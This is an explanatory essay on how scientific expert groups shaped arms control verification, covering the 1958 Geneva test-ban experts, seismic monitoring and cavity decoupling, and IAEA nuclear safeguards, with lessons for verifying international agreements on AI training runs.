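# Technical expert groups in arms control negotiations and what they suggest for verifying AI agreements

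## What verification is and how scientists enter a negotiation

Arms control verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A state that limits its own weapons wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, and how well it can know this depends partly on physics, chemistry and engineering, which few diplomats have studied. Since 1958, governments have therefore several times given part of the problem to organised groups of scientists. Some of those groups helped to produce working inspection systems and others did not. Their record is relevant to proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which again raise the question of who establishes what can be checked when states want an agreement but distrust each other, and how that knowledge reaches negotiators.

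### Monitoring and judgment

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, gives the usual definition of verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. This covers two jobs, usually done by different people. Monitoring is the technical collection of data, by instruments or human inspectors. Governments later judge whether a party has complied.

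People use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably in everyday speech, as Edward Ifft notes in *Witness for the Prosecution*, but practitioners distinguish them. Inspectors under the US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a finding of violation may rest on information unavailable at the site. The US Senate receives a formal verification assessment with each treaty that a president submits, and according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the intelligence agencies will probably send their own monitoring assessment.

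Most people verify things every day. In Disarmament Forum's *Arms control verification* (2010), Ola Dahlman, a specialist in monitoring nuclear tests, gives the example of checking one's change in a shop. Counting the coins is monitoring. Deciding whether the cashier cheated or made a mistake takes judgment, because the count alone may not show which it was. A customer who only glances at the money will notice a missing banknote but not a missing cent. The smallest shortfall the customer would reliably notice this way is the detection threshold. A customer who miscounts and accuses an honest cashier has raised a false alarm.

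In arms control, a detection threshold is the smallest violation that a monitoring system can find with a stated probability. A claim that a network "can detect" an explosion of some size means little without that probability. A system that reacts to fainter signals catches smaller violations, but it also raises more false alarms because it reacts to more innocent events. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War some people were too quick to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions and pipeline fires as attempts to blind satellites.

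Verification can deter some violations that fall below the threshold of reliable detection. Dahlman quotes General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban for the US president, on the "gray area" in which an evader cannot be sure of escaping discovery. How far below the threshold deterrence extends depends on what the violator stands to lose, and UNIDIR and VERTIC concede that verification can do little to deter a state that does not mind getting caught.

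An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to a place where compliance is in question. Some inspections check a state's own declaration, for instance by counting missiles at a base the state has listed. Others, which treaties call challenge inspections, go to places where nothing forbidden should be. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a declared site holds what the state reported. It is much harder to show that undeclared sites hold nothing forbidden, which takes a lot of information from many sources and never quite reaches proof.

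Managed access is inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which diplomats, officials and military experts simulated talks on nuclear warheads. The participants proposed that the owner of weapons material could change its form before the first inspection, so that inspectors could confirm its type and quantity without learning how the weapon worked. A related tool, the information barrier, uses a detector to measure the radiation from a sealed object and electronics that report only whether the readings fall inside an agreed range. A positive result reveals design details if the range is too narrow, while a dummy made of other radioactive material might pass if it is too wide. Physicists can work out what each setting would reveal and what it would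 let through, but it is up to the governments that bear these risks to choose between them.

### How much checking is enough

Governments' attempts to define adequate verification have been circular. In 1978 the UN General Assembly called for "adequate measures of verification satisfactory to all parties concerned", which makes adequacy whatever the parties will accept. *Principles of Verification* (Hinderstein, 2003) reproduces sixteen principles that the Assembly endorsed in 1988. Under one of them, states can determine whether a method is adequate only in the context of a particular agreement.

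Paul Nitze, a US arms negotiator, offered a more usable test in the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles. He considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Scientists can say how soon a monitoring system would probably detect a violation of a given size, but they have no special authority on which size is significant or how fast the other party could respond.

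The answer can also change while the instruments stay the same, so a system that was good enough for one treaty may be too weak for its successor. Suppose monitors might miss a tenth of a country's warheads. Mayhew and colleagues point out that this matters far less when the country has 4,000 warheads than when it has 100, even though the missing tenth is 400 warheads rather than 10. Hidden weapons matter more as other countries' arsenals shrink, and in a world without nuclear weapons one or two could be decisive.

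The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides a verification regime into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Scientists do much of the monitoring and analysis, and they can warn drafters against language that nobody could check. Evaluation, when a government decides whether the evidence amounts to a breach, is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". International bodies may collect the data and a treaty's executive council may reach a collective view, but a panel of government experts told the United Nations in a 2007 report that member states remain ultimately responsible for assessing compliance.

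Technical evidence still matters because it determines what an agreement can achieve. If no instrument can tell two kinds of event apart at a distance, a treaty that relies on telling them apart needs inspections or a different rule. Negotiators can still deadlock when they have this evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union settled for a partial test ban in 1963 after they failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

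Allan Krass wrote in *The politics of verification* (SIPRI, 1985) that a technical problem once solved stays solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. This is a good reason to do the science early and preserve the results, but it is weaker when the monitored activity keeps changing, because a method that works on today's equipment may fail on future equipment.

Some quantitative evidence supports the importance of politics. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using six variables such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, so risk does matter. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, while START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty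 on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons. The researchers attribute such outliers to the political conditions of each negotiation. The scores are useful as a rough guide, but they depend on weights the researchers chose and measure what a treaty provides for rather than whether cheating is caught.

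### What an AI agreement would have to check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a simple AI agreement that would need checking. A few leading countries agree that nobody on their territory may begin a high-risk training run without approval from an independent safety auditor. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. A run might count as high-risk based on how much computing power, or compute, it uses, which engineers often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each country would want to know that the others were not secretly training unapproved models, and a country that could not find out would have a reason to break the rule first.

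The terms of arms control apply fairly well to AI agreements. The detection threshold would be the smallest forbidden training run that monitors could find with a stated probability. A false alarm might be a large permitted computation, such as a climate simulation, that looked like AI training from outside the building. Managed access would have to protect a developer's code and data while inspectors confirmed what the chips had done, and researchers have been working on methods for this since 2023. Verifying other rules would take more than counting operations. Baker also imagines a rule that training must stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective benchmark, and checking compliance would require testing the model.

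Baker chose the nuclear comparison because both kinds of agreement would restrict companies as well as governments, involve closely held secrets, face well-resourced opponents and require a nationwide inventory of dual-use items, meaning equipment or material with both civilian and military uses. In 2023, however, AI security ranked fairly low among governments' concerns, so they would probably have accepted less cost and intrusion than for nuclear agreements. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties, and checks triggered by specified events, to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. They are extrapolating from weapons treaties, but their conclusion is plausible.

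### Three positions for an expert group

Much of the relevant history involves three institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is a standing forum where states negotiate arms treaties by consensus.

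A technical expert group is a body of scientists with a formal mandate to answer technical questions for negotiators or for a treaty organisation. It can work before governments start to negotiate, during the negotiations, or after the treaty exists. Groups working at different stages tend to differ in who appoints their members, whom the members speak for and who receives their findings.

Before negotiations, an international body usually sets up the expert group and receives its report. The newest such group, the UN Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has not yet met. The resolution creating it, which appears in a briefing book from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), passed by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It schedules four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. The UN Secretary-General selects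 the group's 21 members from member states' nominees, based on technical expertise and a wide geographical spread. Members serve in a personal capacity, and what they agree does not commit their governments in any later negotiation.

The title of such a group does not reliably show whom its members represent. An earlier UN Group of Governmental Experts discussed the idea of this scientific group in 2022 and 2023, and its members too took part in their personal capacities, according to Open Nuclear Network (2023), whose director was one of them. By contrast, fifteen of the sixteen members of the panel that produced the 2007 United Nations report held posts in foreign ministries or diplomatic missions, and the other was a professor of international law. They needed more than ten months of consultation after their last meeting to reach consensus, and the Secretary-General then passed their report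 to the General Assembly. A panel like that can establish what governments are willing to say about verification, but it is not equipped to measure what a seismometer can detect, which was the kind of work that the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) took on in Geneva from 1976.

In a negotiation, technical experts sit on national delegations. Their government appoints them, and they speak for it and report to the head of the delegation and the ministries at home. Both teams that negotiated New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, included former inspectors from START I, and the Congressional Research Service credits their experience with helping the two countries adapt the older rules. This arrangement lets experts advise negotiators directly, but it limits their independence because they cannot easily publish a finding that undercuts their delegation's case.

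Once a treaty is in force, experts can advise the organisation that carries it out. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) is the clearest case. The Director-General appoints its members from candidates whom member states nominate. The members serve as individuals and advise the Director-General. They help keep an existing system up to date and do not negotiate treaty text.

One person can occupy all three positions in turn. Dahlman chaired the GSE from 1982 to 1996, before and during the test-ban negotiations, and then for ten years headed the working group on verification in the commission preparing the treaty's organisation.

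### Five features for comparing the groups

Groups that worked decades apart, on different weapons, are comparable on five features: mandate, membership, practical tests, reporting line and timing.

The mandate is the agreed text that defines what the experts may and may not study. Small differences in its wording matter a good deal. The 2022–2023 group had instructions to "further consider" verification issues, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Nobody could have expected measurements from that mandate, because it only asked the group to discuss the issues. Membership covers who appoints the experts, whom they speak for, and what they know how to do.

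Practical tests are trials of a method on real equipment, preferably with people from rival states taking part. Reports cannot replace them. Researchers have spent decades developing instruments to identify warheads behind an information barrier. Mayhew and colleagues describe some of these systems as fairly mature, but no treaty has ever used one. The reporting line runs from the experts to whoever receives their findings, and the main question is whether the recipient can act on them.

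Governments disagree most openly about timing. The 1988 UN principles call for attention to verification at the outset of negotiations and at every stage, but governments dispute whether scientists should start even earlier, when no negotiation is in sight. In a 2025 reply to the UN, the Russian Federation pointed out that the 2022–2023 experts never agreed on whether to develop methods in advance to help future negotiators, and took this as a sign that the underlying concepts were not ready.

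The objection has some merit. A monitoring system is designed around the limits in a particular treaty, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a system built for one agreement may be useless for another. But some of the knowledge needed for verification hardly depends on the treaty. For example, scientists need to know how far away a seismic station can detect an explosion of a given size, and how often an earthquake would be mistaken for one. The answers depend on rock and instruments, and the data take years to collect.

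## The Geneva experts and the partial test ban, 1958–1963

In the summer of 1958, eight governments sent scientists to Geneva to find out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Fallout from atmospheric tests had built public support for a ban, and the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were discussing one. President Eisenhower proposed the meeting in April. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that ending tests was a political matter rather than a scientific one, but he agreed to the meeting in May.

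The two sides never agreed what the meeting was for. Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of early work on a comprehensive test ban treaty, Soviet officials took this to mean a treaty was coming and the experts would settle the details. American officials wanted to learn whether a treaty was feasible at all. Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent only three junior observers with the American delegation, led by James Fisk.

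Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American experts to treat their task as "a purely scientific technical job". But *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) found, from records and interviews with participants, that nobody in Washington had decided how small an explosion the monitoring system had to detect. The scientists had to choose that threshold themselves, because the number of stations depends on it.

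The Conference of Experts sat from 1 July to 21 August. Its members agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air and the sea. They argued longer over aircraft that would collect debris, because Soviet officials feared spying. Eventually they settled on flights by the host country's own planes with foreign observers aboard. A deep underground test was a much harder problem, since it releases no debris and leaves only seismic waves to detect. The experts had data from one such test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier that the United States had set off in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

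### How seismologists locate and identify an event

Wind, surf and traffic keep the ground constantly vibrating, and a station detects an earthquake or explosion when its recording suddenly changes character. Analysts then have to work out which detections at different stations belong to the same event. This is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier test.

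To locate the event, analysts use the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the Earth faster than any other seismic wave. They must solve for four unknowns, which are the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. Each station supplies one arrival time, so they need at least four observations, as Ringdal (1987) states in *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The analysts start with a trial location, calculate when the wave should have reached each station, and adjust the location to find the best fit between the calculated and recorded times. Extra stations reduce the effect of errors in any one reading. By the 1980s, global networks could typically locate a well-recorded event to within a few tens of kilometres.

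Explosions and earthquakes can be told apart by how they move rock. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. In 1958 the experts accepted this "first motion" test as their only seismic means of telling the two apart. The test could show that an event was an earthquake but not that it was an explosion, and it worked only if the first movement stood out from the noise. In practice P waves often grow gradually out of the background, and Richards and Zavales judge the method very unreliable.

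Seismologists later found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with P waves of the same size, so analysts compare the magnitude measured from the P wave with the one measured from the surface wave. One underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same P wave would have reached about 6.1. James Brune and colleagues published an early version of this result in June 1963, too late to affect the test-ban talks.

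### The choice of 170 control posts

Fedorov first proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts, supplemented by existing earthquake observatories. Western scientists would not rely on observatories run by a possible violator, because swapping a few wires in an instrument would make an upward movement look like a downward one. They estimated that the Soviet network alone would identify 90 per cent of underground explosions of 20 kilotons but only 5 per cent of those of 1 kiloton.

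Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, worked out an alternative that required a clear first motion at five stations and a 90 per cent chance of identifying a 1-kiloton explosion. They concluded that meeting this standard would take about 650 posts. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, then presented a compromise based on the same kind of analysis. He raised the threshold for reliable identification to 5 kilotons, which cut the network to 160–170 posts on land and about ten ships.

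Fisk suggested that the experts describe all three networks and the capability of each, which would have left the choice of threshold to governments. Fedorov insisted on a single recommendation. Fisk then asked Washington whether Penney's network carried an acceptable risk and got no answer. The Western delegation agreed to the network anyway.

Each post would have about ten seismometers and thirty specialists. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter parts of the continents. Scoville's account for the CIA, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, put 15 to 20 of them in the Soviet Union. The experts expected the network to identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons. It would also detect 1-kiloton underground explosions, but it could distinguish only a small share of them from earthquakes. By Scoville's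 account, 5 kilotons was therefore the limit for reliable identification, although *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991) describes it as the limit for detecting underground tests.

The experts estimated that 20 to 100 events a year of 5 kilotons or more would remain unidentified, and inspectors would investigate these. A team would search the suspect area for fresh tunnels, mine shafts or signs of test equipment. If suspicion was strong and the location precise, it might drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought teams should also inspect the sites of some smaller events, chosen at random, so that nobody could feel safe testing below the threshold. The experts wrote only that the control organisation "can send" a team. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted each case decided separately,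 with a veto.

Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate a test suspension and a control system based on the experts' report. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three powers soon stopped testing. For the next three years, negotiators treated 170 to 180 control posts as a fixed starting point, although the calculation for underground tests relied on data from a single explosion.

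### New data and a way to hide explosions

The United States had carried out eight more underground tests in Nevada just before the talks began, but only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave enough seismic data to evaluate the network. Those two changed the American estimates a good deal. Seismologists concluded that Rainier's magnitude was 4.06, not 4.25 as they had estimated. Because small earthquakes outnumber larger ones, a lower magnitude for a given yield meant that more earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion. The first motion also had to be three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice, before analysts could trust it.

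In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviet delegation that the network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told the Senate that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, compared with the 20 to 100 in the experts' report.

These estimates depend on how magnitude rises with yield. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of ground motion, so one whole unit means a tenfold change in the size of the waves. For a typical explosion in the wet volcanic rock of the Nevada Test Site, Richards and Zavales quote a formula from 1981:

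magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.92. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, which gives a 5-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92 + 0.57, or 4.49.

Early in 1959, American scientists learned of a way to make those numbers much smaller. The physicist Edward Teller, who strongly opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the network. Albert Latter, Richard's brother, returned to the idea of setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it and transfers energy to the ground efficiently. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could reduce the seismic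 signal by a factor of up to 300.

A reduction of that size lowers the magnitude by the logarithm of 300, or about 2.48. The Berkner panel, a group of scientists appointed by the White House to look for ways to improve the network, was less pessimistic and judged that a cavity could probably make an explosion look like one with a tenth of its yield. In the Nevada formula, this tenfold reduction lowers the magnitude by 0.81.

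| Explosion | No cavity | Apparent yield cut tenfold (Berkner panel) | Signal cut 300-fold (Latter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.92 | 3.11 | 1.44 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.49 | 3.68 | 2.01 |

The muffled values are only illustrative, but they show how much depended on the network's detection limit. Romney believed that Penney's network would reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. If he was right, a 5-kiloton explosion would have gone undetected even with the smaller reduction. Richards and Zavales put the limit for such a network at about 3 to 3.5, low enough to detect the same muffled explosion. If Latter's factor of 300 was achievable, nothing proposed at the time would have detected it.

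Small chemical explosions in 1959 and 1960 supported the theory, although the 1960 series pointed to a factor lower than 300. Building a suitable cavity was also hard. In 1962, a US project planned one for a test of just 100 tons, which was expected to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965, the project had spent more than $3.2 million and had not begun construction.

The US government kept decoupling secret until late 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Jacobson and Stein argue that this damaged the public debate. Critics of a ban had to base their case on the Nevada data, although cavities worried them much more, and supporters could not respond to the argument about cavities because they had not heard it.

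The Berkner panel reported in March 1959 that existing technology could recover much of the lost capability. Raising the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 would make first motion much easier to read. Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 per cent of 1-kiloton events. The panel also called for a research programme with annual budgets of about $18 million. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The government provided the money, and its research programme, Project Vela, soon included a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations.

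### The experts divide

Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the Nevada results. Tsarapkin argued that somebody could always produce new information and that political talks needed a fixed basis, which the 1958 report supplied. His argument was reasonable as diplomacy, but it left no way to correct a figure that the first experts had based on very little evidence. Their conference had ended after seven weeks, and no standing body existed to revise its findings, whereas the GSE could revise its own designs from 1976 onward.

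Tsarapkin eventually proposed a second technical meeting himself, and Technical Working Group II met late in 1959. Some of the Soviet objections were legalistic, such as the complaint that the seismographs in Nevada differed from the models specified in 1958. Others were scientific. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The delegations also disagreed about readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave these readings out, but the Americans included them in the average, which lowered the estimated magnitudes of the two explosions and made monitoring look harder.

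Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, had told the 1958 conference that cavities would not work, but he accepted Albert Latter's calculation once he saw it. He and Latter presented the decoupling theory to the Russians, who, he recalled, "seemed stunned". After several sessions the Russians conceded that the theory was sound, but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice.

The delegations also disagreed about who should carry the burden of proof. Soviet scientists wanted inspections only where an event showed positive signs of being an explosion. Western scientists replied that no such signs existed and proposed criteria that, according to the Soviet side, would have opened most recorded events to inspection. The group could not agree on a joint statement and instead produced an account of its proceedings with four annexes. One contained agreed recommendations for technical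 improvements, and the other three gave the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

The additional data had made the delegations less likely to agree. In 1958 the Soviet delegation had made concessions on aircraft, control posts and inspections to get a common report, and Scoville concluded from its conduct that Moscow did not then intend to test in secret during a moratorium. By late 1959 a change in an estimated magnitude could mean many more foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, so both delegations had a stronger reason to dispute the estimates.

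### Seven inspections or three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also asked for a quota of about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that everyone also temporarily refrained from smaller tests, but did not accept the quota.

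The threshold set the same magnitude for both sides but would have allowed the United States larger explosions. By the 1981 formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later tested, it corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons, because the rock there transmits waves more efficiently. There was an early hint of such differences in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves equal to those of a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. Albert Latter said he did not accept the statement because it came without confirming details, but Richards and Zavales consider the reported result about right.

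Political events then interrupted the technical work. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. The United States resumed its own tests two weeks later. When talks restarted in 1962, eight non-aligned countries suggested an international commission of scientists to examine suspicious events. They deliberately left it unclear whether a country could refuse an inspection, and each superpower interpreted the text as supporting its own position.

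Meanwhile, the science was becoming more favourable to a ban. Researchers in Project Vela found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 that older records had suggested. They expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. The United States dropped its threshold and reduced its demand for inspections, first to about twelve and then to between eight and ten.

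After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to consider sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on its territory. In early 1963 it offered three stations and two or three inspections a year. The United States asked for seven of each, and neither side made further concessions.

Seismology could not determine which number of inspections was right. Suppose inspectors chose at random among the 10 to 15 unidentified events expected each year, and one of them was a secret test. Three inspections would give a 20 to 30 per cent chance of visiting the right place, and seven would give about 47 to 70 per cent. Even at the right place, the inspectors might find nothing. Swedish scientists doubted that a team would often recover radioactive debris, and American scientists increasingly agreed. Somebody still had to judge what chance of discovery would deter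 a government from cheating. Soviet leaders also feared espionage, and President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, where support for a comprehensive ban looked too weak even if the two sides agreed on a number.

Khrushchev announced on 2 July 1963 that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a comprehensive treaty, and the Americans tried to arrange meetings between their seismologist, Frank Press, and Soviet colleagues. The Soviets replied that all of them were away or unavailable. On 25 July the three powers agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspections or control posts, so each party would rely on national technical means, which are methods a country can use without entering another's territory.

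### Unready science or convenient doubt

There is a good case that the science was not ready. The experts had based a worldwide network on one explosion and an identification test that turned out to work badly. Later tests kept surprising them. In December 1961 the United States fired a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico, and it produced larger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan test. Wave speeds also varied so much between regions that analysts placed the explosion about 130 kilometres deep, which would have led them to classify it as an earthquake. Its true depth was about 350 metres. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that Gnome fell outside the 200-square-kilometre area that the Soviet Union had proposed to open to inspectors.

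Schmalberger counters that the verification issue could also "hide a lack of political will". Before the Geneva experts met, Teller had already argued that evaders would beat any control system. Soviet negotiators used procedural objections to avoid unwelcome data and treated the number of inspections as a political choice. Bad motives do not make an argument wrong, however, and Bethe's acceptance of decoupling is strong evidence that the concern was genuine. The size of the errors in some official estimates is more telling. Romney had told the Senate that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero.

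Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network. Seismologists could identify about 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were deep or well out at sea, and could identify the rest by comparing surface waves with P waves. Richards and Zavales estimate that with the network's control posts as well, monitors could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, roughly a tenfold improvement on the capability the US had sought.

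This is strong evidence that the problem could be solved, but not that scientists had solved it by 1963. The surface-wave method was only just emerging, and the existing stations would have needed reinforcing to cover Europe and Asia properly. Much of the progress also came from monitoring the underground tests that the treaty allowed. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) summarises a 1969 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that tests of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect worldwide, but that those below 1 kiloton were still hard to detect, especially in cavities.

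The scientific explanation therefore fits 1959 better than 1963. In 1959 the experts had good reason to doubt their own network, even if some of them stated the new estimates with too much confidence. By 1963 the evidence was improving, and the US government had accepted that monitoring would be imperfect and was prepared to sign a comprehensive ban with seven inspections and seven automatic stations. The remaining obstacles were a gap of four or five inspections a year between the two sides and doubts about the Senate, and better seismometers could not have resolved either.

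## How nuclear safeguards got their numbers, 1970–1990

The Partial Test Ban Treaty had no inspectors, but the next big arms control treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), did. It came into force on 5 March 1970 and recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other states that joined gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also required them to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, to make sure none of it went into explosives. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards.

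The agency now had to follow material through a country's entire nuclear industry, and it had never worked on this scale. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway, and according to an IAEA booklet (1983), its rules from the 1960s mainly covered particular plants or shipments. The treaty also had limits that inspectors could not remedy. A state could still use nuclear material for military purposes other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, and it could withdraw at three months' notice.

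### The bargain in the model agreement

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which only some member states sit, set up a committee to draft the inspection terms. The committee, later known as Committee 22, was open to every member state. Its members were government delegations, not independent scientists, although some delegates came from the nuclear industry or national atomic energy bodies.

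Governments argued about the committee's mandate before it met. Spain wanted the committee to revise the IAEA's whole safeguards system, and many Board members sympathised. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970) describes how the United States, Britain and Italy limited the mandate to NPT agreements. They offered a statement that the committee would consider the effects on other safeguards afterwards.

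Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalled in *Safeguards* that the delegations wanted different things. States with little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some would have kept the existing rules. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had seen the inspection terms. They feared that safeguards would hold back their industries while those of the nuclear-weapon states went unchecked. States outside the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it. The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 and settled every difficult point without a vote, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971).

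Its text became the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs an agreement on this model accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. In return, inspectors on routine visits may see only the accounting records and certain "strategic points" agreed in advance. In an article published alongside Ungerer's, Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained that these are the places where material is easiest to measure, contain or observe. Inspectors who stay there see fewer commercial secrets and disrupt less of the plant's work.

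The agreement also caps the time inspectors can spend in each country. Very small sites get at most one routine inspection a year. Each reactor adds one-sixth of an inspector's working year to that country's cap, while a commercial plutonium plant can add several working years, enough for continuous inspection. The country can reject individual inspectors and keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises.

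Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who also took part, wrote that the technical experts and the IAEA's staff had run out of time to agree on what some of the principles meant. He wondered whether more discussion would have changed the paragraphs on inspection frequency. The committee left much of the detail to later arrangements with each state.

The bargain worked well at getting states to join the treaty. West Germany, Italy and other members of Euratom, the European nuclear authority, ratified it in 1975, and Japan followed in 1976. The treaty had 118 non-nuclear-weapon states as members by the end of 1982. Of the non-nuclear-weapon states outside it, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were known to be running plants without safeguards.

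### How material accountancy works

Inside a declared plant, the main method is material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas" and measures material as it enters and leaves each one. At the start of an accounting period, staff measure everything in the area. They then record each receipt and shipment. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the amount that ought to be there at the end. To find out what is actually there, staff usually have to stop the process, clean out the equipment and measure the contents. The difference is called "material unaccounted for":

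material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of material, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If the staff find 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The state keeps these accounts and reports the figures. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and measure a random sample of the material themselves.

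The difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material. The model agreement therefore requires the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. A missing 0.8 kg means very little if the standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) is 1 kg, but it needs an explanation if the standard error is 0.1 kg.

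Under the agreement, inspectors should achieve "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of its nuclear material, but the text does not define either term in numbers.

### The advisory group that supplied the numbers

The IAEA's Director General set up the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) in 1975, and one of its first jobs was to interpret those terms. Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, describes it in *SAGSI*. The Director General chooses the members, of whom there were originally ten, from experts nominated by member states, with their governments' consent. They serve as individuals, although most belong to the safeguards establishment in their own countries. The group reports to the Director General, who approves its agenda, and much of its work is answering technical questions from the IAEA's staff.

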